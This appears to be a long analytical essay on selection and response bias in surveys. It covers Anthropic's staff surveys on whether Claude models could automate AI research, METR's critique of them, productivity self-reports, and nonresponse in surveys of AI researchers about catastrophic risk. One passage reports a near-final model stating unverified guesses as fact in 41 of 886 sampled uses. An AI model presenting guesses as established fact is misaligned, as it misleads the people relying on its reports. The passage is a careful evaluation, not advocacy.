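The 15% figure should therefore make a sceptical reader only slightly more confident in the sample. Suppose the reader thinks the sample is equally likely to be sound or moderately biased in the industry's favour. If Anthropic would have published a figure this low 90% of the time with a sound sample and 60% of the time with a biased one, the reader's estimate of the chance that the sample is sound should rise from 50% to 60%.

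## What can a survey of a developer's own staff show?

A company's employees can judge a model before anyone outside has used it. In February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a safety threshold called AI R&D-4. Under its policy at the time, a model crossed this threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to identify the main risks of the model pursuing unintended goals and explain how it had reduced them. It relied on the survey because the model did too well on most of the automated tests for them to rule the threshold out, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety.

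Anthropic asked 16 of its own staff whether Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher in their area after three months of improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that connects a model to files and other programs). Eleven called this unlikely, three called it likely, and two thought the model could do the job already. Several of the five who answered "likely" or "already" had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

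### METR's review

Anthropic used the same survey in a risk report as its main evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic showed METR the survey questions and summaries of the five follow-up conversations.

METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but the risk report still stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR called that inaccurate. An accurate statement would be that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after follow-up, and one didn't directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it dropped this objection from its updated review.

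The answer options were another significant problem, because the lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 employees would have ticked this box whether they put the chance at 1% or 30%, and the tally would have been 0 out of 16 either way. But a 30% chance is hardly "very low", which is how Anthropic described the overall risk. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

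The wording may also have encouraged people to say no. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, the level of safeguards at stake, and staff read in the first line that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling that level "out or in". The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it reasonable to tell staff the survey's purpose but recommended more neutral wording. It rated the framing a minor issue, along with the one-sided follow-up and the small sample.

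These problems with options and wording are response effects, and surveying every employee would not have removed them. The small sample adds a separate uncertainty. If 10% of Anthropic's technical staff thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, a random sample of 16 would include none of them nearly one time in five. The sample also wasn't random. METR asked Anthropic to describe in future how much access participants had to the model and for how long.

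METR also questioned whether a sincere "no" from every respondent would be enough. A model could greatly speed up AI development without completely replacing a researcher if it ran experiments and analysed the results by itself while people chose the research direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Its main reasons were its own tests of the model and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR says it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original risk report. Its agreement is therefore not an endorsement of the survey, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review.

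### Correcting only one kind of mistake

Following up only with people who answered yes can bias a survey's count, even if every correction is right. Suppose five of 16 employees think a model can replace a researcher, but three of them misread the question and answer no, while three of the other 11 misread it and answer yes. The initial count of yes answers is five, which matches the number who hold that view. Rechecking only those five answers corrects the three mistaken ones and lowers the count to two.

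| Stage | Yes answers from the 5 who think yes | Yes answers from the 11 who think no | Total yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| After checking only the yes answers | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| After checking everyone | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The first total is right by luck because the mistakes cancel. Checking only the yes answers removes three mistakes and makes the total worse.

If *a* people wrongly answer no and *b* people wrongly answer yes, the initial count of yes answers is off by *b* − *a*. Checking only the yes answers and removing the wrong ones leaves the count off by −*a*, so it can be too low but never too high.

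One-sided checking is still sensible when few people truly think yes. If each of the 16 employees has a one in ten chance of giving the wrong answer and only one truly thinks yes, then on average 1.5 people will wrongly say yes and 0.1 will wrongly say no, so nearly all the mistakes are among the yes answers. If five truly think yes, the one-sided check changes the average error in the yes total from 0.6 too high to 0.5 too low. The three mistaken "no" answers in the table are therefore an unusually bad case.

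Anthropic had a reason to question the five employees who said yes, since several had given inconsistent answers. Anyone who imagined an easier threshold than the real one would also tend to say yes, so checking the yes answers was a good way to find that mistake. But an employee who imagined a harder threshold would have wrongly said no, and Anthropic doesn't report checking for that. If all five had misunderstood the question or changed their minds, some of the other 11 might have too, and asking them would have taken 11 more messages.

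A conversation can also change answers that were not mistakes. METR notes that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer when talking to a colleague than when filling out a form, though it had no reason to think Anthropic put heavy pressure on these five.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledges this kind of bias in a different context. Staff claimed early on that the model had made major research contributions by itself. Anthropic investigated each claim and found a real contribution, but one that was smaller or different than first thought. It notes that investigating only positive claims creates some selection bias, since nobody was looking for contributions that staff had underrated.

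### How the survey changed between models

Anthropic asked staff some version of the replacement question for at least four models.

| Model | Staff | How Anthropic chose them | Answers on replacing an entry-level researcher | Reported productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 7 | A few technical staff | 0 yes | Median 25% among the 6 who gave a number |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18 | Mostly from the top 30 users of Claude Code | 0 yes, though 2 called it a near-complete replacement | Median 100%, mean 220% |
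| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | Heavy users and others, including infrastructure staff | 5 yes at first, 0 in the published result | Median 100%, mean 152% |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 | Not stated | 1 yes, and 4 who saw a 50% chance within three months | About fourfold, from a separate survey |

These results don't form a trend because both the sample and the wording changed. For Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, staff spent more than two hours testing the model on their own work, and Anthropic then asked them whether the model could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher. For Opus 4.6, the question allowed for three months of improvements to the software around the model, which makes a yes more likely.

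The productivity figures show how much results can depend on which staff are surveyed. The mean gain fell from 220% for Opus 4.5 to 152% for Opus 4.6, although the newer model was generally more capable. Anthropic describes the lower figures as more modest than those from surveys of its heaviest users. It had deliberately widened the sample because those users may do work that is unusually easy to automate. But it recognised that people need a lot of experience with a model to judge what it can do.

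Anthropic also changed its rule for interpreting the answers. For Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, it had decided in advance to conclude that the model had not reached the threshold if fewer than half of the participants thought it could replace a junior researcher and the median productivity boost was below threefold. It set no such rule in advance for Opus 4.6. The first answers would have met the old rule, since five of 16 participants said yes and the median boost was twofold (a 100% gain). Anthropic could therefore have reported the five dissenting answers and reached the same decision without contacting anyone.

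Before any follow-up, the shares for Opus 4.6 and the next model, Mythos Preview, were nearly the same, at five of 16 (31%) and five of 18 (28%). The published totals make the change look sharp because Anthropic questioned people again for Opus 4.6, after which no one said yes, but didn't do so for Mythos Preview. Of the five counted for Mythos Preview, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance with three months of work. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would also go down after a "clarifying dialogue". They probably would if it questioned only those five people, but questioning everyone could move the numbers either way.

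By then the survey mattered less, because Anthropic had changed its policy. A model now met the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically sped up AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. Anthropic based its decision that Mythos Preview fell short mainly on its own daily use of the model, as judged by its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. The officer relied partly on conversations with employees. These are also evidence from staff, but outsiders can't tell who took part or how many disagreed.

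Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 has no tally of staff answers in its assessment of AI research. Anthropic relied on daily use again and on internal productivity measures that it mostly kept private for competitive reasons. It also examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of the model and found that the model had stated an unverified guess as fact in 41 of them. Sampling work records has an advantage over a survey because it can include researchers who are too busy or bored to answer questions.

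### Reported productivity

When Anthropic asks its staff about productivity, a high answer is a flattering one. Its August 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers asked for their names. Anthropic (2025) reports that 68 of them responded to posts in channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The other 64 were among 207 people the company messaged across 20 teams it chose, a response rate of 31%. Respondents said on average that they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They recalled figures of 28% and 20% for a year earlier.

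Suppose the 64 people who answered the messages also reported an average gain of 50%, and the 143 who didn't answer had gained an average of 30%. The average for the whole group would be about 36% (0.31 × 50% + 0.69 × 30%), so the survey's average would be 14 points too high. Anthropic acknowledges that people who were especially engaged with Claude, or had strong opinions about it, may have been more likely to respond. It also warns that staff may have exaggerated because they weren't anonymous, and recommends anonymous surveys in future.

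Anthropic's questionnaire also offered more answers for gains than for losses. Its productivity question had one option for getting less done, one for no significant change and six for getting more done. An unsure respondent who picked an option near the middle of the list would have reported a gain of between 20% and 60%.

Anthropic had some evidence besides people's impressions. Code changes completed per engineer per day rose by 67% when the engineering department adopted Claude Code. This makes it unlikely that the reported gains were imaginary, though a count of code changes doesn't measure their value. In the survey, staff estimated that 27% of their work with Claude was on tasks that nobody would otherwise have done.

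Eight months later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview card reported a much larger gain, with technical staff estimating their productivity at roughly four times what it would be without AI. The figure is a geometric mean, which is less affected by a few very large answers than an ordinary average is. For answers of 2, 2 and 16, the ordinary average is 6.7 and the geometric mean is 4. According to METR, the survey was a poll of 130 people on Slack, so it probably missed employees who ignore such polls. The old rule required a median below threefold, so the survey result would have failed it if the median was also close to fourfold.

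Anthropic argued that a fourfold gain for individuals doesn't make AI progress four times as fast, since researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that the gain less than doubled the overall pace of progress, and thought that doubling it would take a productivity gain about ten times larger.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what the fourfold figure means. It could mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as it would help to have staff without AI do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood considers this very unlikely, and would expect highly automated AI research much sooner if it were true. Staff might instead have meant that their current tasks would take four times as long without AI. That is a much weaker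 claim, because they may have taken on many of those tasks only because AI made them easy.

Redwood gives a rough model of why the difference matters. If staff work L times as fast and computing power stays the same, then

speed of AI progress = ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓

The exponent is below 1 because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. The final third represents progress from training on more computing power, which faster staff don't affect. With L = 4, progress is about 1.75 times as fast, close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as a warning sign. Redwood's low-confidence guess for L is 1.55, which makes progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Redwood also finds exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with L = 4 these make progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

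The model also gives a doubling at L = 5.3, far below the roughly fortyfold gain that Anthropic's estimate implies. Redwood infers that if the staff answers are supposed to measure something like L, Anthropic may be relying on its own model of AI progress, which differs substantially from the public ones. In that case, Redwood says, Anthropic should publish its model or let outsiders review it. Redwood also suggests that the answers may instead mostly reflect general impressions and don't clearly correspond to L or any other measure. It asks Anthropic to publish the question and how long people spent answering it, or to say so if the poll was quick.

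Unusually, Redwood would also rather hear from employees who understand exactly what the question means and have thought about it carefully than from an unbiased sample of the staff. This makes sense if the aim is to learn what the model can do, because someone who has worked out how to automate most of a job with it knows more about its abilities than ten colleagues who haven't tried. But such a sample would be a poor guide to how much the average employee gains from the model, and a company that handpicks informed employees can also pick the ones it agrees with.

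### Checking self-reports against the clock

METR's best-known evidence against self-reports comes from a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced software developers worked on real tasks, and METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. Afterwards the developers thought AI had reduced the time they needed by about 20%, but AI had increased it by about 19%. METR summarises this as an average overestimate of 40 percentage points.

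AI tools have since improved so much that the slowdown is out of date, but the trial still shows that people can be wrong about whether a tool helped them, even when they have just used it and their employer doesn't sell it. Anthropic's engineers reported a 50% gain in output, which means that the same work takes a third less time. An error of 40 percentage points would turn that saving into a small loss. The error in Anthropic's survey may well have been smaller. Anthropic points out that the trial's developers lost time on the kinds of task its staff said they keep for themselves, such as those that require a lot of unwritten knowledge about a large codebase.

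Measurements can also suffer from selection bias, as METR reported in 2026 after trying to repeat the trial. Some developers didn't want to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back tasks they were unwilling to do without it. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer submits only tasks where AI makes no difference, the trial will find no benefit, however carefully METR randomises. Some of the apparent exaggeration in self-reports could therefore be due to the trial underestimating the benefit.

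To get better answers, METR asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 both how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they produced. The median answer was 3 times for speed but 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording. METR gives an example of why these differ. Someone spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and works at normal speed the rest of the time. The week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI, even if the website is of little use. METR guesses that some Anthropic staff reason this way when they answer surveys and so overestimate their productivity.

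METR also looked closely at the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see some of the finished work from two of them, and it was confident that both had exaggerated.

METR's survey isn't a neutral standard for judging Anthropic's figures. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, compared with a much higher share of its own staff and their contacts. METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200, which may have brought in some people with little interest in the subject. Its own employees reported the lowest gains in value of any group. METR tentatively suggests that they knew about the earlier trial and corrected their estimates, but they may have corrected too far or do work that AI helps with less. METR's staff, like Anthropic's, gave answers that fitted what their employer had published.

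### The expectations gap

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its staff whether AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Of the 1,334 respondents, 91% said it would, compared with 39% of the 10,980 US adults in Morning Consult's survey. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, on average, compared with 28% among US workers.

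NDTV doesn't give the number of employees Anthropic invited, so a reader can't calculate the response rate but can still work out how much nonresponse could matter. If 60% of staff answered, the true share expecting a Nobel-level discovery is between 55% (0.6 × 91%), if everyone else would have said no, and 95%, if everyone else would have said yes. Even if everyone who didn't answer would have said no, the share among staff would be higher than the public's 39% as long as more than 43% of staff answered. Nonresponse is therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap between Anthropic's staff and the public.

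The more important selection took place when people decided to work at Anthropic. Some of the difference comes from having technical jobs and using AI. According to TecnoAndroid, US workers in computing, engineering and science expected AI to be able to do 33% of their work, and regular AI users among them expected 40%. Using this group as the comparison instead of all US workers narrows the gap from 47 points to 35. Self-selection could account for much of the rest, but so could the type of work, since writing software may be easier to automate than running a laboratory.

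Employees' knowledge could also explain the gap. The Chinese technology site IThome, citing *Business Insider*, notes that Anthropic's staff have larger budgets for AI tools and often try models before release. TecnoAndroid doubts that this access is the reason, because staff should then also think more highly of today's AI. In fact, about a quarter of each group thought that a current system could plan, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. Nine in ten employees expected AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public.

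This argument is evidence against staff having secret knowledge of current models, but not against their knowing how quickly models improve. An employee who has seen several unreleased models fail at a task and the next one succeed has good evidence about the pace of progress. Staff and the public could also agree about today's AI by coincidence, if some of the public overrate it because they have rarely tested it on hard problems.

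Loyalty and money also make the answers harder to interpret. Employees of a startup usually own shares in it, and TecnoAndroid notes that the value of AI companies depends heavily on what people expect AI to do. Staff may therefore want to believe in rapid progress, or want others to. But some of their answers were not good publicity. IThome reports that most of the staff surveyed expected US unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, while most US workers expected it to stay at about 8% or lower.

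The same interests can also push answers in opposite directions on different surveys. An employee who wanted to please Anthropic would report large productivity gains but deny that a new model had reached a threshold that requires extra safety work. The final results for Opus 4.6 fit that pattern: productivity doubled, and no one said the model could replace a researcher. They also fit honest answers, because a tool can double someone's output without being able to do the job alone. Anthropic had less to gain from a low count than it might seem, because it said the case for ruling out the threshold was weaker than for any earlier model and prepared the extra risk assessment anyway.

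Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, explained the decision to publish the staff's expectations by saying that the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in its use of AI, so what happens there may show what is coming elsewhere, IThome reports. That is plausible for working habits, such as how often people delegate tasks, but for opinions it depends on why staff are so confident. If their confidence came from using the models, other people may come to share it as they use similar ones. If they were already confident when they applied for the job, the public may never share it.

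In September, a second Morning Consult survey of 7,613 adults found that 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39% a month earlier. This is closer to the staff's view, but two surveys of different samples a month apart are too little to establish a trend. Anthropic could learn more by asking new employees the same questions in their first week and again a year later. If about 90% already expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 when they arrive, they didn't form that view at Anthropic.

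## Who answers surveys of outside AI researchers and scientists?

Most people who study AI don't work for the company whose models they are judging, so surveys of published researchers avoid some of the problems of staff polls, such as loyalty to an employer. But researchers get a lot of email, and their views on the future of AI may affect whether they answer a questionnaire about it.

The best-documented example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which no developer pays for. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the survey, and its lead researcher, Katja Grace, has directed every round. Critics still regard the organisers as having a stake in the results, because some of their funders also support work on the dangers of advanced AI. They suspect that the survey overstates how worried researchers are.

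### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences to take its surveys. Since 2023, it has also invited people who have recently published in one journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for.

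| Round | Whom AI Impacts invited | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | A random half of the authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | Authors at five conferences and one journal | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |

For the last column, respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023, 58% gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave it at least 10%.

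AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024 but doesn't appear to have published the results. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". *FAQ*, a defence of the method that Grace posted on the AI Impacts blog that October, still described the results as "coming soon".

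### How the organisers tried to limit selection

The organisers write to each researcher individually, so enthusiasts can't pass a link around. In 2023 they collected about 21,800 names and found working email addresses for 18,459. They first offered $50 to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so they offered $50 to everyone. They also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. Payment gives people with little interest in the subject a reason to take part, as it did in the bird-watching experiment.

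The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. It named the University of Oxford, the University of Bonn and AI Impacts, and linked to earlier rounds, so a curious recipient could work out that the survey would ask about risk. In 2022 Grace had tried invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about advanced AI. Every combination had a response rate of 8–9% before most of the reminders. Grace says this was not a careful experiment. It also compared only response rates, which can stay the same while the mix of respondents changes.

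The organisers also compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents, using public information about them.

| Group | Presence among respondents | How the group's answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% as common as among nonrespondents | Same median estimate of extinction risk as academics, 5% |
| Women | 66% as common as among nonrespondents | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad |
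| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average | 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average | Median extinction estimate of 10% among those who studied there as undergraduates, compared with 5% for North America and Europe |

None of these differences suggests that the survey greatly exaggerates worry about AI. If anything, the shortage of people from Asia would make it understate that worry. But public records show where people work and how often others cite them, but not what they think about AI. If sceptics in each group were less willing to respond, the comparison would not show it.

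In the 2023 survey, 95% of respondents finished, and they couldn't skip the question about good and bad outcomes. Another 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing. If they had all answered and put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, the share of respondents putting it at 5% or higher would have fallen from 58% to just under half.

The 2022 round is weaker in this respect, since only 73% of respondents finished. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. Researchers may have become less worried, but unworried people may also have been more likely to quit the 2022 survey partway through. The median was 5% in both years, so the dropouts probably matter less for that figure.

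### The objections

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) collected criticism of the 2023 survey from several researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because many seemed to him to come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. His refusal is a clear case of nonignorable nonresponse, because his opinion of the subject kept him out of the sample.

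Grace acknowledges a few refusals of this kind. The 2024 invitation included a link for people who didn't want to take part to explain why. Only 12 of the tens of thousands invited used it, and two of them said they feared that such research would lead to campaigns to slow AI down or draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Grace estimates that perhaps 10% of nonrespondents have such motives and thinks even that is unlikely. Twelve answers are too few to show how common these motives are, particularly as people with strong objections have more reason to explain themselves than people who are busy.

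Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't respond to strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that the survey reached too many junior people, who get less email. The organisers' own comparison supports her suspicion, since heavily cited researchers were underrepresented among respondents, but those researchers gave almost the same answers as everyone else. Answers varied more with time in the field. Among people who had worked in their field for at least 20 years, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents.

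Mitchell also objected to the sampling frame, which leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers who attend them may care more about present harms such as discrimination than about extinction. Adding four venues to the original two in the 2023 round had little effect on the answers, but the new ones were also general AI venues, so we can infer little from this about how ethics researchers would have answered.

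The article also reported criticism of the questions. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Dietterich disliked having to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. Better recruitment wouldn't fix these problems, and wording can matter a great deal. In the combined forecast from 2023, machines had an even chance of beating humans at every *task* by 2047, but didn't reach an even chance of being able to do every *job* until 2116. The organisers assigned these questions at random, so selection can't explain the 69-year gap.

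Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little incentive to please funders. Grace adds that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 paying respondents to reduce bias and then introduce bias on purpose. This is a reasonable argument against deliberate distortion, but it doesn't address critics who think the organisers chose their questions sincerely but from a particular point of view.

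### What the answers of uninterested researchers rule out

Grace's main evidence against selection bias comes from respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People who have barely considered a topic are unlikely to recognise a survey's organisers or to spend 15 minutes answering it to promote a view.

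This is strong evidence that committed campaigners didn't produce the headline figure. There were also too few of them to do so. Only 10.3% of respondents had thought about the subject "a great deal", the answer one would expect from people who work on AI safety. Even if all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, 53% of the other respondents would have done so too, and the median without the first group would still be at least 5%.

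But this argument is based only on comparisons among respondents. Among researchers who have never thought much about superhuman machines, those who find the idea silly may delete an email about "the future of AI progress", while those who find it intriguing may click on it. The respondents who have thought little about the subject would then include too many who find it intriguing, and their median would be too high for reasons unrelated to campaigners.

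The argument also can't show whether well-informed sceptics are missing. Dietterich had thought about these questions, so his refusal affects the results for people who had thought a lot about them. That group's median extinction estimate was 9%. Grace and colleagues caution that people may think about AI's effects because they are already concerned. Refusals by informed sceptics could be another reason for the higher figure.

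A median can hide differences between groups when many people give round numbers. If 51% of one group and 65% of another put the chance at 5% or more, both groups can have a median of 5%. Means are more sensitive to such differences, but a few very worried people can also move them more easily. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) give a median of 5% and a mean of 16% for the broadest version of the 2023 extinction question.

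### How much would a difference in willingness matter?

If concerned researchers are k times as likely to respond as everyone else, the sample overstates the odds of concern by the same factor:

true odds = odds among respondents ÷ k

If 40% of respondents are concerned, the odds of concern among them are 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67. If concerned people were 1.5 times as likely to respond as others, dividing by 1.5 gives true odds of 0.44, which is a share of 31%. If they were three times as likely, the true share is 18%. The table applies the same correction to two of the 2023 results.

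| Concerned people's response rate, relative to everyone else's | If 40% of respondents are concerned | Gave an extremely bad outcome at least 10% (38% of respondents) | Gave it at least 5% (58% of respondents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 50% | 48% | 67% |
| The same | 40% | 38% | 58% |
| 1.5 times | 31% | 29% | 48% |
| Twice | 25% | 23% | 41% |
| Three times | 18% | 17% | 31% |

The median of 5% is fairly sensitive to who responds. Corrected for nonresponse, it would fall below 5% if people with higher estimates were at least about 1.4 times as likely to respond as people with lower ones. With an overall response rate of 15%, that means rates of roughly 17% and 13%. In the experiments on topic interest, an interesting subject raised the odds of cooperating by about 40%, which at such low response rates makes people about 1.3 times as likely to respond. A 1.4-fold difference is therefore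 plausible, although a vague invitation should make it smaller.

The broader finding, that many AI researchers take the possibility of catastrophe seriously, is much less sensitive to response bias. Even if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, about one researcher in six would put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. For the difference to be that large, about a third of worried researchers and only a ninth of the others would have to respond, which is unlikely given that the invitation didn't mention risk.

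The bias could also go the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. If these researchers also worry less, the top row of the table applies, so the survey would understate concern and its forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones would be too early. The forecasts would also be too early if the survey attracted both enthusiasts and worriers, since both tend to think AI will become very powerful.

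### Pursuing the people who refused

An organiser can learn more about nonrespondents by asking them again. Müller and Bostrom (2016) tried this in an earlier survey, run in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They invited four groups and asked a similar question about the long-run effects of human-level AI. The invitation mentioned *Superintelligence*, a book Bostrom was writing about the dangers of such systems.

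| Group | Responded | Average chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 18% |
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 8% |

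The first two groups had attended conferences that one or both of the authors had organised or hosted, so they knew who was asking. Their estimates were two to four times as high, and they were much more likely to respond, so they supplied about two-thirds of the answers despite being only about a third of the people invited. The published average for all respondents is 18%. Weighting each group by the number of people invited lowers it to about 12%, but this corrects only for differences between the groups. Within each group, people who were more worried may still have been more willing to respond.

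Müller and Bostrom worried about the opposite group, people who think human-level AI is unlikely or a confused idea. Their letter asked people to respond "even (or especially)" if they considered the exercise misguided. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI who had given a keynote at the first conference, refused anyway. He told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," and called it a waste of time.

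Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 nonrespondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to respond. Of the three who did, two, both from the most cited authors, expected human-level AI earlier than their group's average. The third's date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was earlier than the group's mean but 55 years later than its median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the idea that nonrespondents expected human-level AI later, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for a confident judgment.

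The follow-up sample was also selected. The 25 people who ignored both the original invitation and a personal appeal are the most likely to resemble Dreyfus, and the follow-up produced no information about them. Müller and Bostrom also did not report whether the three who replied differed from other respondents on risk.

Even if Dreyfus had answered, Müller and Bostrom might have left his answer out of their averages, because they excluded answers of "never". Only 4% said there would never be an even chance of human-level AI, so including them would barely change that result. But 16.5% said there would never be a 90% chance, so leaving them out makes the typical date for that milestone too early. In 2023 Grace and colleagues instead treated "never" as 100 million years, which keeps the sceptics in the median.

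### The 2019 survey

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers who had published at the two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2016. Of the 2,652 people contacted in 2019, 524 (20%) responded. Respondents had lower h-indexes (a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite it) than nonrespondents and were more likely to work in universities. AI Impacts found the same two differences in 2023, so they are probably typical of surveys of AI researchers. Such surveys tend to miss people at AI companies, among others.

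The team saw no evidence of "concerning levels of response bias". But 214 of the 524 respondents skipped the questions about when human-level AI would arrive, and after a few other exclusions the forecasts come from 296 people, 11% of those contacted. Someone who thinks such forecasts are worthless has a reason to skip the questions. The team's comparison of respondents with nonrespondents doesn't cover this second round of selection.

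The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 2%, compared with 5% in every published round of the AI Impacts survey. The two surveys defined human-level AI differently, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the lower figure from a similar group of researchers is a reason not to treat 5% as the field's settled opinion.

The team also wrote again to the 352 people who had responded in 2016, and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. Their combined forecast for a 50% chance of human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076. Because these are the same people, a change in who responded can't explain the shift, though with only 49 people it could be chance. Those who responded again still weren't typical of the 2016 group. Only 14% of them had studied in Asia as undergraduates, compared with 29% of those who didn't respond again, and researchers who studied there tend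 to expect human-level AI sooner.

### Scientists and a developer's survey

A developer that surveys scientists in other fields benefits commercially if they appear to use AI often and gain a lot from it. The joint study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech draws on a survey of 637 US and UK researchers. How far their answers apply to other scientists depends on how the team recruited them, whether they knew that Google was involved, and how many people declined.

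Each of these could matter more than sample size, which gives a margin of error of at most 3.9 points. Suppose, for illustration, that 35% of scientists use AI every day and that these daily users are twice as likely as other scientists to answer a survey about it. Daily users would then make up 52% of respondents, an error of 17 points. The difference in willingness to answer would probably be much smaller if the invitation had gone to members of a research panel and hadn't mentioned AI. An invitation from MIT might also produce less bias than one from Google, as the university's name did in the charity experiment.

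A sample with too many daily users would make AI look better on some questions and worse on others. It would overstate how much time AI saves scientists on average, but it could also overstate how many have run into AI's mistakes, because people who never use it don't encounter them.

*Charting AI's Role in Scientific Discovery*, an open call to scientists, lists Google.org, Google's charitable arm, as a supporter. Before asking for scientists' views, Renaissance Philanthropy, which ran the call, tells them that AI's momentum in research is "hard to overstate" and mentions the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. AI Impacts took care to avoid cues like these, although a scientist who has found AI useless might respond despite them. An open call also has no list of invited people, so nobody can calculate a response rate or identify the scientists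 who read it but did not respond.

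## Which survey results do sponsors publish, and when?

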